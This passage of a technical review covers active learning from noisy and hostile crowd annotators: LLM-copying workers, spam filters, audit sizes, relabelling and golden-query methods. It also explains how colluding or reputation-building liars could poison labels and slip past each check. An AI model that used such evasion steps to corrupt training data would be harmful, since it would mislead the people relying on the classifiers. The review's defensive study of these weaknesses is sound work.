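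An honest minority with a common viewpoint can form its own cluster, because its disagreements with the majority fall on particular items. The majority rule then labels that cluster hostile. If the project instead trusts one named person, the classification depends on that person's views, and choosing someone from the minority would mean labelling the majority hostile. The algorithm combines the rejected cluster's answers into a single label per item and counts that as one more annotator, so a minority of 18 would be reduced to one vote.

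Ibrahim and colleagues note that some methods model the dependence between annotators whose errors are correlated, whereas methods built for adversaries treat these annotators as outliers and filter them out. Both kinds of method start from the same correlation, so choosing between them requires an assumption about why it exists.

### Matching answers from a common source

Workers who use the same AI model can also produce correlated labels without wanting to harm the classifier. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study workers who paste in answers from a large language model (LLM). They cite an earlier finding that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers did this on a summarising task.

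Their test compares workers only on items to which the LLM gave the same answer. Among comments that the LLM called offensive, for example, careful workers will still distinguish some from others, so their labels will match more often when they judge the same comment than when they judge different ones. A worker who copies the LLM says "offensive" every time and matches equally often in both comparisons, so the score is close to zero. The requester has to guess which LLM the workers use or find one that gives similar answers.

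Zhang and colleagues checked the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five LLMs. The weaker assumption, which covers workers who copy or click at random on some items and answer honestly on the rest, held when the requester and the workers used the same model. The stronger assumption, needed for workers who think about the item before deciding how to cheat, usually failed. The researchers conclude that catching the second group may take many verified answers.

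### How often filters remove honest people

Few datasets can be used to measure wrongful exclusion, because projects usually delete the labels of people they reject. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two they could use. In one, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 items, and the project identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work, and the project identified 40 as spammers. Both projects inferred who was a spammer from several kinds of evidence, so some of these judgments may be wrong.

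The researchers ranked the annotators with three common filters and removed the lowest scorers. The first filter was each annotator's average agreement with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often each person gives the true answer and how often they answer from a fixed habit.

A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the annotators correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second, because those are the shares who aren't spammers. On the first dataset, average agreement and MACE beat that baseline only while they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. On the second, no filter beat it at any setting. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of the annotators, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

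Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout. A filter based on agreement can miss them, because someone who always chooses the most popular answer scores fairly well, and better than someone with an unusual but sincere opinion.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, makes the related argument that standard measures of data quality reward high agreement, which a project can raise by dropping the annotators who disagree.

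Knowing which group each annotator belongs to can help. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE so that each group can have its own correct answer for an item. The paper simulated 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the standard methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

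NUTMEG relies on group labels that come from outside the answers, for instance from a questionnaire. Ivey and colleagues also allow projects to infer groups from behaviour, but that would bring back the original difficulty. A ring of liars who answer alike would also form a group, and NUTMEG would estimate a separate truth for it.

### Why active selection weakens the tests

All these statistics need many items labelled by more than one annotator, but active learning tries to avoid buying so many labels. Suppose a learner queries 200 items and sends each to five of 50 annotators chosen at random. Two annotators will then have fewer than two items in common on average, and Kleindessner and Awasthi's algorithm needs at least three. If the learner buys only one label per item, annotators have no items in common, so their disagreements can't be counted.

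Small samples also make honest annotators look suspicious. If 95% of items are positive and each annotator labels ten, 60% of perfect annotators will answer "positive" every time, just as someone who never reads the items might. More data helps, but in the worst case, under Kleindessner and Awasthi's bound, halving the error in a worker's estimated reliability takes 256 times as many shared items.

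The queried items are also hard. Two annotators with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items, and a project needs about ten shared items to distinguish them from two people clicking at random, who agree on 50%. If the annotators' accuracy falls to 60% on the items the learner selects, they agree on 52%, and the project needs about 2,500 shared items.

Hard items can even make annotators look as if they are colluding. Suppose half the labelled items come from a random starting batch, where annotators err 10% of the time, and half are hard queries, where they err 40% of the time. Each annotator's average error rate is 25%. Independent workers with that error rate on every item would agree 62.5% of the time, but these annotators agree 67% of the time because they struggle with the same items. A test that ignores difficulty will wrongly attribute the extra agreement to collusion.

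Kleindessner and Awasthi also assume that the items are a random sample and that the project decides in advance who labels each one. An active learner chooses items in response to earlier answers, so neither assumption holds. It may also stop querying the items that would expose an error, as the bisection search did after the lie about item 512.

### How many trusted labels an audit needs

A random audit avoids these problems. The project draws items at random from the whole pool, gets a trusted label for each, and compares it with the crowd's label. If an error affects a share f of the pool, the chance that n random items include at least one case is

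1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a bias makes the crowd's label wrong on 5% of items, the probability of finding at least one error with 60 trusted labels is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If lies affect only 0.5% of items, the same probability requires about 600 trusted labels. The number required is roughly 3/f, where f is the fraction of items the crowd labels wrongly.

| Share of items affected | Trusted labels for a 95% chance of at least one case | For at least three cases |
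|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | About 630 |
| 0.5% | 598 | About 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 6,300 |

The last column matters because a single wrong label proves little. If annotators mislabel items 10% of the time and five of them vote on each item, 0.9% of the majority labels are still wrong. Even in a crowd with no bias, an audit of 60 items finds at least one error about 40% of the time. Three wrong labels on the same kind of page are much better evidence of a pattern.

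In active learning the crowd has labelled only a small part of the pool, so the project also has to buy crowd labels for the audit items. With five votes each, 60 items require another 300 queries. Auditing only items the learner has already queried would avoid these extra queries, but those items are unusually hard and may leave out the affected region. The project can instead compare the trusted labels with the finished classifier's predictions. In the bisection example, 76 random trusted labels would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 items that the shared bias made the classifier mislabel. For the lie that made it mislabel a quarter of the pool, 11 would have been enough.

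An audit needs far fewer checks if the project knows which group of pages to sample. If liars have mislabelled half of the pages that mention one company, five random pages from that group will include at least one lie with 97% probability, even if the group makes up only 1% of the pool. The project should choose its audit items after the crowd has answered, as Steinhardt and colleagues do with the requester's own ratings, so that nobody can answer carefully only on the items it will check.

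### From behaviour to intent

With enough labels, a project can find annotators who always give the same answer, annotators whose answers match each other's too closely, and groups that differ from the rest on particular items. With trusted labels, it can also tell which side is right and in which direction the errors go. But none of this reveals a motive. If an honest misunderstanding and a coordinated lie would produce the same labels, then by Bayes's rule those labels do not change the odds between the two explanations.

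Evidence other than the labels can change the estimated probability that a group is hostile. Suppose a project estimates from experience that 2% of dissenting groups are hostile, then finds that all the accounts in one such group were created within the same hour. If that is 30 times as likely for a hostile group as for an honest one, the probability of hostility rises from 2% to 38%. That justifies a closer look, but the group is still more likely to be honest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding signals such as the time people spend on each item, their acceptance rates on earlier jobs and their answers to unambiguous test questions. These signals mostly identify carelessness, and a hostile annotator who is careful can pass all of these checks.

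A project can also explain the disputed rule to all the annotators and see who changes their answers. People who misread the guidelines will probably correct themselves. Those who keep dissenting may be hostile, or they may understand the rule and think it is wrong.

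## Which defences work against honest error?

When errors are honest, a project can usually keep its annotators and change how it uses them. If the errors are independent, it can buy more labels for doubtful items or send each item to an annotator likely to label it correctly. Neither helps much against a shared bias, because correcting the bias takes information from outside the crowd.

### Buying second opinions

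Money spent on a repeat label can't be spent on labelling a new item. Suppose a project can afford 300 labels on a two-class task, and its annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently. It can label 300 items once and get about 60 wrong, or label 100 items three times each, take the majority label, and get about 10 wrong. If the annotators are right 95% of the time, the choice is between 300 items with about 15 wrong and 100 items with about one wrong, and the larger set will often be more useful. Lin, Mausam and Weld point out in *Re-Active Learning* that traditional active learning leaves out the option of asking another annotator to relabel an item.

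Zhao, Sukthankar and Sukthankar (2011), in *Incremental Relabeling for Active Learning with Noisy Crowdsourced Annotations*, buy repeat labels only where the existing ones look doubtful. Their selection rule adds two terms:

score(x) = uncertainty(x) + λ × inconsistency(x).

The learner chooses items using two measures, combined with a weight λ that should be larger when the annotators are less reliable. The first is how much a label for x would narrow the version space. The second is the entropy of the labels on nearby items, which is high where those labels conflict. After choosing an item, the learner accepts a label only if more than half of the votes support it. Otherwise it asks for another vote, and if there is still no majority after seven, it discards the item. For example, if the seven votes split three, two and two, ordinary voting would accept the most popular label, but this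 rule discards the item.

In a simulation with 20% random errors, ordinary voting over repeat labels cut the classifier's error to about 5%, and the stricter rule cut it further. Zhao and colleagues also simulated what they call systematic error by making half of the items hard enough that workers mislabelled them 40% of the time. Because the simulated workers chose among the wrong answers at random, the correct answer was still the most popular, so this simulation tested item difficulty but not bias shared across workers.

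Real workers were harder to deal with. Seven people on Mechanical Turk labelled each one- or two-second clip of someone cooking, and their answers were so noisy that active learning made the classifier worse over time, even under the stricter rule. The researchers also asked workers which objects they could see. Inferring the action from both answers made the labels significantly more accurate. A worker who can't tell what someone is doing may still recognise a bowl and a whisk.

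Hostile annotators can make the stricter rule fail without winning a vote. If three of the seven voters lie and one honest voter makes a mistake, the correct label gets only three votes. The learner then discards the item, or accepts a false label if the mistake matches the lies.

### Comparing new items with old ones

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, put new and already labelled items on a single scale. An item's score estimates how likely its current label is to be right, and the learner buys the next labels for the items with the lowest scores. For an item that already has labels, the score is

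s = (w_M p_M + w̄/K + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j).

Here p_M is the classifier's probability for the current label, p_j is the probability that this label is right given annotator j's answer, and K is the number of classes. The weights w_M and w_j reflect how much trust is placed in the classifier and in annotator j, and w̄ is the average annotator weight. The term w̄/K acts like one extra annotator who guesses at random, which keeps the score down while an item has few labels. For an item with no labels yet, the sums over annotators disappear and the classifier's top prediction serves as the current label.

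Suppose there are two classes, every weight is 1, and an annotator's answer is right with probability 0.8. If the classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.7 on each of four pages, the scores are:

| Page | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.60 |
| One label, matching the classifier's prediction | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.67 |
| One label, contradicting the prediction | (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.53 |
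| Ten labels, split five to five | (0.7 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 12 | 0.52 |

The learner would check the contradicted label before buying a label for the new page, and would leave the confirmed label alone. The classifier's prediction for a page must come from a copy that has not trained on that page, or it may repeat the wrong label. In the last row, a page whose votes keep splitting evenly stays at the front of the queue, even though Goh and Mueller meant the guessing term to steer queries away from items that already have many labels. Like uncertainty sampling, the method can keep buying labels for items that more labels won't settle.

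Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on a robot's sensor readings with simulated annotators, who were wrong 15% of the time, and on photographs with real human labels. ActiveLab produced more accurate classifiers than the rival methods on both. The rivals aggregated labels by majority vote while ActiveLab used its own weighted vote, so part of the gain may come from the voting method. Goh and Mueller also varied the simulated annotators' error rate and found that allowing repeat labels never hurt and became vital above about 20% error. Repeat labels help most when errors are random, as the simulated ones were.

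The weights are open to collusion. An annotator's weight is

w_j = 1 − (1 − g_j)/(1 − A),

where g_j is how often annotator j agrees with others on shared items, and A is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If A is 0.5, honest annotators who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items and get a weight of 0.36. Colluders who give identical answers, and who share items only with one another, get a weight of 1. Each of their votes then counts almost three times as much as an honest one.

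### Choosing the best annotator for each item

Instead of collecting several opinions, a learner can look for the one person most likely to be right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers*, observe that someone with a poor overall record may be reliable on particular items. A child might do badly at identifying the places in landscape photographs but well at labelling cartoons. Their method, CEAL, scores each combination of an item x and an annotator a:

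Q(x, a) = q_a(x) × r(x) / c_a.

The classifier's uncertainty r(x) is 1 minus its highest class probability for x, and c_a is the annotator's price. The annotator's estimated accuracy on x, q_a(x), is based on their answers to the most similar items in a small trusted set, with closer matches counting for more.

Dividing by price can favour cheap guesses. For the same item, an annotator who is right 90% of the time and charges 5 scores 0.9/5 × r(x), or 0.18 r(x). An annotator who flips a coin and charges 1 scores 0.5 r(x), so the learner chooses the one who guesses. CEAL avoids this only if it can find items on which the cheap annotators have a good record.

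Huang and colleagues tested CEAL on 12 standard datasets with five simulated annotators, priced from 1 to 5, with more accurate annotators costing more. For the same total cost, CEAL trained more accurate classifiers than seven alternatives, including always asking the most accurate annotator and always asking the cheapest.

CEAL is easy for a hostile annotator to exploit because it buys one label per item and nobody checks the answer. An annotator can build a good record by answering the trusted items correctly, and then lie. CEAL estimates accuracy only from the initial trusted set, so later lies never lower the estimate. A liar can also ask for a low price to receive more queries.

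### Eight methods and real annotators

Most tests of these methods use simulated annotators. Totakura and colleagues instead compared eight methods using the Upwork labels described earlier, which cover news articles, consumer complaints and film plots. When a method queried someone about a text, the researchers looked up the answer that person had actually given.

Four of the methods select only the items, and the researchers assigned annotators to them at random. These methods are random selection, entropy sampling, Coreset (which picks items that represent the whole dataset) and BADGE (which picks uncertain items that differ from one another). The other four also select the annotators. ActiveLab and incremental relabelling collect labels from several annotators for an item, while CEAL and ImpOr try to pick the single best annotator.

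Every method started with 500 correctly labelled texts and chose more to label from 2,500 others over ten rounds. Annotators cost between 1 and 10 units per label, with more accurate ones costing more, and each method could spend 100 units per round. After each round the researchers retrained the language model BERT and tested it on 10,000 correctly labelled texts. They averaged the results over three runs.

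No method did best on every dataset. On the news articles, ActiveLab, incremental relabelling and ImpOr did best, though their lead over random selection was not statistically significant at this budget, as it was at budgets of 50, 200 and 300. On complaints, ActiveLab significantly outperformed incremental relabelling and ImpOr, but not CEAL or Coreset. On film plots, incremental relabelling did best and ImpOr did significantly worse than every other method. Relabelling therefore tended to beat choosing a single annotator. With 28 pairwise comparisons per dataset, one or two could look significant by chance.

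Totakura and colleagues explain the result on film plots by label quality. Incremental relabelling added only about four plots per round, but three had the correct genre. ImpOr added about 28, of which only 13 were correct. The counts for the other methods and datasets complicate this explanation:

| Method | News articles per round (correct) | Complaints per round (correct) | Film plots per round (correct) |
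|---|---|---|---|
| Random items and annotators | 18.7 (13.3) | 18.8 (13.5) | 20.1 (11.4) |
| CEAL | 16.4 (7.7) | 10.1 (8.2) | 17.0 (14.0) |
| ActiveLab | 18.4 (6.6) | 19.0 (8.0) | 23.3 (10.2) |
| Incremental relabelling | 4.3 (3.3) | 4.2 (3.1) | 4.1 (3.0) |
| ImpOr | 10.1 (2.9) | 14.2 (4.5) | 27.6 (13.0) |

A classifier's performance must depend on which items a method chooses to label, as well as on the number and proportion of correct labels. On film plots, CEAL collected far more correct labels than incremental relabelling, and a higher proportion of correct labels, but trained a significantly worse classifier. On both news articles and complaints, more than half of ActiveLab's labels were wrong, but it was still among the best methods.

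The clean starting set may also have made methods that add few texts look better, simply because they leave it mostly unchanged. Over ten rounds on film plots, incremental relabelling added about 41 texts to the 500 correct ones, and about 2% of its final training set was mislabelled. ImpOr added about 276, and about 19% of its final set was mislabelled. Adding few texts wouldn't have that advantage in a project that starts with few trusted labels.

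The ranking of methods also depends on which annotators are available. When Totakura and colleagues used only the three most accurate annotators for the news articles, CEAL improved considerably, but ActiveLab got slightly worse because those annotators were expensive and its budget covered fewer items. With only the three least accurate, every method deteriorated quickly. Incremental relabelling took about 30 seconds to choose one round of queries, while CEAL took between 13 and 24 minutes and ImpOr between 22 and 37.

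### Sampling again near a suspect label

All the methods so far require either several annotators or a trusted set. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, consider a project with one annotator and only a few labels per class. With so little data, a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which items to label, so the usual approach is to choose typical items that cover the dataset. An item covers its neighbours, the items within a fixed distance of it. ProbCover repeatedly selects the item with the most uncovered neighbours, then marks those neighbours as covered.

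A wrong label undermines ProbCover because the mislabelled item becomes the only example for its whole neighbourhood, which ProbCover won't sample again. Shafir and colleagues' method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling (NAS), checks the labels after every small batch. If a label looks wrong, NAS treats the neighbourhood as uncovered again, so the learner can query a different item from it.

One of the two main checks splits the labelled items into three parts, trains simple models on different combinations of them, and flags a label if fewer than half of the models predict it. The other tracks how strongly a model favours the given label over the best alternative early in training, since models usually learn correct labels before they fit wrong ones. Both checks use features from a network that has already learned, without labels, to represent similar images in similar ways.

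NAS asks about a new item rather than repeating the question because the researchers think the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake. This reason is weaker with several annotators, and they suggest that relabelling could help in that case.

Human errors create a further problem because they cluster among similar items. Shafir and colleagues tested this on photographs in 100 classes, where 40% of the human labels were wrong. They tried to predict whether each label was wrong from the labels of the 20 most similar images. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting "correct", so the clustering was modest. A learner that keeps requesting labels in a region with many errors can waste its labelling budget there. A weighted version of NAS therefore reduces the priority of items near suspect labels to 1 − q, where q is the estimated error rate. At 40%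 error, such an item counts 0.6 times as much as an ordinary uncovered one.

NAS improved on ProbCover with several kinds and rates of simulated error, including when the researchers replaced their checks with a perfect one. On the human labels, the weighted version of NAS generally did better than ProbCover and slightly better than the ordinary version. But on a dataset of clothing photographs from shopping websites, the check's estimate of the error rate was wrong, and the researchers had to supply the true figure of 38%. A real project would need trusted labels to measure its error rate.

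Neither check catches a shared bias that affects a whole region. When every nearby satirical page is labelled "news", the models predict "news" too, and a correct label looks suspect. A hostile annotator can produce the same effect by consistently mislabelling neighbouring items. Scattering contradictory labels around one region would draw more queries to it under the unweighted version, but under the weighted version it would push queries away and leave the region poorly covered.

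### When the whole crowd is wrong

In the study by Totakura and colleagues, every annotator was wrong about 36 complaints, 16 film plots and the 89 news articles mentioned earlier, so relabelling can't repair any of them. One of the news articles reports that currency traders are pessimistic about the dollar. Its label in the dataset is "World", but nine annotators chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". Many readers would agree with the nine, so the categories may be at fault.

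If the crowd really is wrong, the most direct remedy is to buy trusted labels for the kind of item it gets wrong. Such labels let Kamar and colleagues' model correct the Galaxy Zoo volunteers, but the researchers had reference answers for half of the objects. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) shows how to use an expert more sparingly. In its example, a junior doctor labels medical images cheaply, while a senior doctor's labels are expensive but correct. The theory allows the cheap labeller's errors to depend on the item in any way, so it also covers a biased crowd in that role.

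The learner runs an ordinary disagreement-based search. Before it requests each label, a second model, the difference classifier, predicts whether the cheap labeller would give a different answer from the expert. If the classifier predicts a difference, the learner asks the expert. Otherwise, it asks the cheap labeller.

Zhang and Chaudhuri train the difference classifier by strictly limiting how often it sends an item to the cheap labeller when that labeller is wrong, then minimising the number of items that go to the expert. They don't simply minimise total mistakes, because sending an item to the expert unnecessarily wastes money, while the other mistake puts a biased label in the training set. If that keeps happening to the same kind of item, more data won't correct the result.

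Training the difference classifier takes labels from both sources, which could cancel the savings. But the classifier only has to be accurate in the region of disagreement, where the learner is still requesting labels. Suppose biased labels may affect at most 1% of all items. If the region contains 10% of the items, the classifier can miss differences between the sources on up to 10% of the items in that region. This is ten times the error rate allowed over the whole pool, so training requires roughly a tenth as many expert labels. The learner trains a new difference classifier at each stage as the region shrinks.

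The saving in expert labels depends on where the cheap labeller is right. If a crowd mislabels satire but reliably labels other pages near the boundary, the learner can send it most of those pages and keep the expert for satire. If the crowd is wrong on everything near the boundary, later stages send nearly every query to the expert. In the worst case, the learner needs the same order of expert labels as it would with no cheap labeller. The difference classifier also has to recognise the items the cheap labeller gets wrong, which is hard if their features don't separate them from the rest.

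Hostile annotators could exploit the comparison with the expert. The theory assumes that the cheap labeller's error pattern stays the same, but liars who recognise the comparison items can answer those correctly and lie on the rest. The difference classifier would then wrongly predict that their other labels match the expert's. Making the comparison items look like ordinary work makes this harder.

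### Changing the question or the crowd

Clearer instructions may prevent some shared errors at almost no cost. The consumer complaint instructions that Totakura and colleagues reproduce list the six categories without defining them. Annotators most often confused complaints about prepaid or debit cards with complaints about bank accounts, and one such complaint describes a card company withholding a customer's money while it checked with the customer's bank. A one-sentence rule for which category takes priority might have settled many of these cases, although Totakura and colleagues didn't test that. Instructions can't correct mistakes that come from what annotators see, such as when a galaxy looks smooth because the image is blurred.

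New instructions don't correct the labels already collected, and in active learning those labels have already influenced which items the learner asked about. In the bisection search with a shared bias, fixing the instructions after the fifth query would have left the false label for item 288 in place, and the search would still have excluded the true cut-off. The project should therefore relabel the earlier items that the new rule affects and also query some random ones. If some annotators are hostile, detailed instructions also show them which cases are close enough for a lie to pass as a misreading.

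Recruiting annotators from other groups helps if they don't share the bias. Annotators who know African American English, for example, may recognise that a word in a tweet is not being used as a slur. But a few such annotators won't change a majority vote. Suppose the original crowd mislabels a certain kind of tweet 70% of the time and the new annotators 10% of the time. If the new annotators provide a fifth of the labels, the average error rate is still 58%, and adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. They need to provide more than a third of the labels before the average falls below 50%. If they provide half, the average is 40%, and a majority of five randomly assigned annotators is right 68% of the time. Sending these tweets only to the new annotators would work better, provided the project knows which tweets are affected. But it would also give a small group control over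 the answers, and a hostile annotator could falsely claim to belong to it.

Totakura and colleagues also suggest asking annotators for a second choice. If nine people had labelled the article about the dollar "Business" but put "World" second, their first choices would still be wrong by the dataset's standard. The second choices would show that the two categories overlap, though not which one is right, and the project could then clarify the rule or ask an expert. The researchers note that few studies have used ranked answers in active learning, and they don't test the idea themselves. Asking for a second choice can't help on a two-class task, where it is always the other class. A hostile annotator could also put the true answer second to look like an honest one who found the choice difficult.

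### When there is no single right answer

For questions such as whether a comment is hateful, correcting the minority may be the mistake. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning*, the method that gives their 2024 paper its name, van der Meer and colleagues train the model to predict how annotators' answers are distributed. The learner first selects an item, either at random or by uncertainty, then selects one person to judge it. Besides random choice, they tried three ways of selecting that person:

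- Label minority picks the annotator who has most often given the answer that is rarest in the data so far.
- Semantic diversity picks the annotator whose earlier items are least like the new one.
- Representation diversity picks the annotator whose earlier items and answers differ most from those of the other available annotators.

The benefits were clearest on the chatbot safety dataset, where the average conversation had 73 judgments. The table compares five approaches by F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that here gives each class equal weight. The last column shows the average score against individual annotators' own answers, for the tenth of annotators the model predicted worst.

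| Approach | Judgments saved | F1 against the majority answer | F1 for the worst-predicted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments | None | 59.0 | 12.3 |
| Random items, all annotators | 0.1% | 59.1 | 13.3 |
| Random items, one random annotator at a time | 36.8% | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Uncertain items, semantic diversity | 38.2% | 63.1 | 18.4 |
| Random items, representation diversity | 30.0% | 58.9 | 16.9 |

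Most of the saving came from asking one person at a time, since choosing that person at random saved nearly as much as the best strategy. The choice of person affected accuracy more than it affected the saving. Even the best approach made poor predictions for the annotators it served worst. The savings also count labels only up to the version of the model that scored best on separate validation data, and a project would have to buy more labels to identify that version.

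The other two datasets had only three or four judgments per item, so the learner had little choice of annotator. On a task about moral values in tweets, the new method saved at most 5.6% of the labels, while ordinary active learning saved up to 12.7%. On a hate-speech task, both saved about 60%. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and varied pool of people for each item. The experiments used existing judgments, but in a live project those people also have to be available when the learner selects them.

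Seeking out unusual opinions can make them look more common than they are. Late in the safety experiment, labels collected by representation diversity showed about the right amount of disagreement on only 17% of conversations, compared with 57% to 64% for the other ways of choosing annotators. Van der Meer and colleagues warn that the search for balance can be too sensitive to very small minorities or noise.

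The method is just as sensitive to sabotage. Under the label-minority rule, someone who always gives the rarest answer is chosen first for the next query, and representation diversity similarly favours people whose answers are unlike anyone else's. A filter based on agreement would remove these annotators, but it would also remove the sincere minority that the method is meant to include.

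## Which defences work against deliberate manipulation?

A hostile annotator can defeat many of the defences against honest error by building a good record before lying, or by voting with accomplices. Some defences, such as Chen and colleagues' CALruption, let the learner recover from false labels without identifying who gave them. Others try to keep false labels from reaching the learner by testing annotators with trusted labels, comparing patterns of answers, making queries less predictable, or controlling who labels what.

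### Spending votes where answers conflict

Majority voting by large random panels protects labels as long as most of the crowd is honest, but the number of votes needed per item grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose 70% of annotators are always right and the rest answer however they like. For a 95% chance that all the labels in a set of 1,000 are correct, a standard bound gives 124 votes per item. For a million items it gives 211, because more panels mean a greater chance that at least one contains too many dishonest annotators. Accepting a few wrong labels would reduce the number of votes needed, but many efficient learning algorithms are only guaranteed to work when every label is right.

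Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, stop this growth by alternating between labelling and learning. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.) If the target error is 1%, the algorithm works like this:

1. It trains a first classifier on a small random sample, with enough votes per item to make all the labels almost certainly correct. This classifier only needs an error of 5%, which takes roughly a fifth as many items as an error of 1%.
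2. It looks for items that the first classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier on a set in which these make up half the weight.
3. It trains a third classifier on items where the first two disagree. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three classifiers.

If each classifier has an error of at most 5% on the kind of data it was trained for, the combined error is at most 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

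The saving comes from how the algorithm finds the first classifier's mistakes. For each item in a large sample, it asks randomly chosen annotators one at a time and stops as soon as a majority of the answers so far match the classifier's prediction. If the prediction is right, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average. If it is wrong, there is at least a four-in-seven chance that the majority never matches it, in which case the item goes to a full panel. Most items therefore need only a few answers, and the large panels are used mostly for a small set that includes the contested items.

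For a small enough target error ε, the average number of votes per item does not depend on the size of the dataset. Each annotator labels just one item, so nobody can build up a good reputation and exploit it later. However, the method saves votes rather than items. The total number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε, as in passive learning, whereas in a bisection search it grows only with log(1/ε).

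### How one trusted answer filters a crowd

When fewer than half of the annotators are reliable, Awasthi and colleagues use golden queries, which are requests for a trusted label. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators are always right and the other 60 may be lying. If 61 or more agree on a label, at least one of them is always right, so the label is correct. If the larger group has 60 people or fewer, they could all be lying, so the item is worth a golden query.

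For example, 55 people call a page news and 45 don't. The project asks an expert and keeps only the annotators who gave the expert's answer:

| Expert's answer | Removed | Remaining | Perfect annotators among those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 45 liars | 40 perfect, 15 liars | 73% |
| Not news | 55 liars | 40 perfect, 5 liars | 89% |

Either way, the perfect annotators now have a clear majority, and the project can switch to the cheaper algorithm. The liars can avoid removal only by giving the correct answer. One golden query is therefore enough when α is close to 0.4. At lower values of α, the project may have to repeat the test, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that it never needs more than 2/α golden queries, which is ten if a fifth of the crowd is perfect. Their algorithm queries only a random panel for each item, so it uses more cautious thresholds than this example.

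The guarantee covers the error rate over the whole pool. An attacker could corrupt only the 0.1% of pages that mention one company without pushing the total error above 1%.

The filter fails when all the annotators share a bias. If everyone labels satirical pages as news, the votes on satire are unanimous and the algorithm never sends those pages to the expert. If 60% of annotators have this bias and the other 40% are perfect, the votes split and a golden query removes the biased 60%. The learner then gets correct labels, but the project loses most of its honest workers because of one kind of page. The algorithm also requires α, the fraction of perfect annotators, to be set in advance. If the project wrongly sets it to 80%, the algorithm will skip the golden queries and accept the majority's answer on satire.

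Without perfect annotators, Awasthi and colleagues no longer guarantee an accurate classifier, but their algorithm can still separate good annotators from bad if more than half have error rates of at most ε and the rest have error rates of at least 4ε. With ε at 5%, two good annotators disagree on at most 10% of items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. The algorithm links annotators who disagree on less than 12.5% of a random sample and keeps the largest connected group. If most annotators share a bias on 20% of items and are otherwise accurate, the algorithm keeps the biased annotators and rejects those who were right.

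### Honest annotators who sometimes slip

Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow honest workers to mislabel any item with a probability of up to η. A golden query then removes the honest workers who mislabelled that item along with the dishonest workers, so repeated queries could steadily shrink the honest group. To rule this out, their proof requires η to be below α/16, where α is now the fraction of workers who are honest.

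Under that strict limit, honest workers can be wrong at most 3.1% of the time if half of the crowd is honest, and at most 1.25% if a fifth is. The Upwork annotators in the study by Totakura and colleagues were wrong on 21% to 43% of texts. When workers meet the limit, the number of trusted labels needed doesn't grow with the dataset. With a fifth of the crowd honest and η at 1%, the formula gives about four trusted labels, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

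Zeng and Shen also present an algorithm that is closer to active learning. It asks workers which of two items is more likely to be positive, uses their answers to sort the items, and then finds the cut-off by bisection. At each step, it checks whether the panel's majority is large enough to trust, and buys a trusted label if not. This check would catch a lie about item 512 in the earlier search. The number of labels grows only with log(1/ε), but the number of comparisons grows much faster, so the algorithm replaces labels with easier questions without reducing the total number of questions. The panels are also very large. If half of the workers are honest and err 1% of the time, a search over 1,024 items with a 5% chance of failure takes nearly 900 workers per step.

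Zeng and Shen show that a majority can be wrong by citing a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. The respondents who got this wrong presumably weren't lying, but the limit on η applies to every item, so anyone who is usually wrong about one kind of item counts as adversarial. A golden query about Philadelphia would remove them all, including those who would have answered every other question correctly.

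### Recovering a common ranking

Golden queries remove annotators one test at a time. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a requester who wants to pick out the best items in a collection. Their method instead looks at all the ratings together and uses the requester's own judgment at the end.

The ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each rater sees only a small random selection of items, and two raters may have none in common. If the table were complete, each row could mark that rater's top fifth of the items. Reliable raters rank items in roughly the same way, so their rows would be nearly identical. Liars can produce other patterns, but if half of the raters are reliable, at most one other group can be as large as theirs.

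A table in which many rows repeat a few patterns has low rank, so its missing cells can be estimated. The algorithm looks for a table of marks between 0 and 1 that gives the most weight to items with high ratings. It limits the table's nuclear norm, which is easier to work with than the rank and tends to be small when the rank is low. It also limits the sum of the marks in each row. Without that limit, a spammer who gave half of the items top ratings would have more influence than an honest rater who was impressed by only a tenth of them.

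The requester then rates some random items. The algorithm scores each completed row by how well its marks match these ratings. It keeps the best-scoring rows, up to the number of reliable raters, and averages them to choose the final set.

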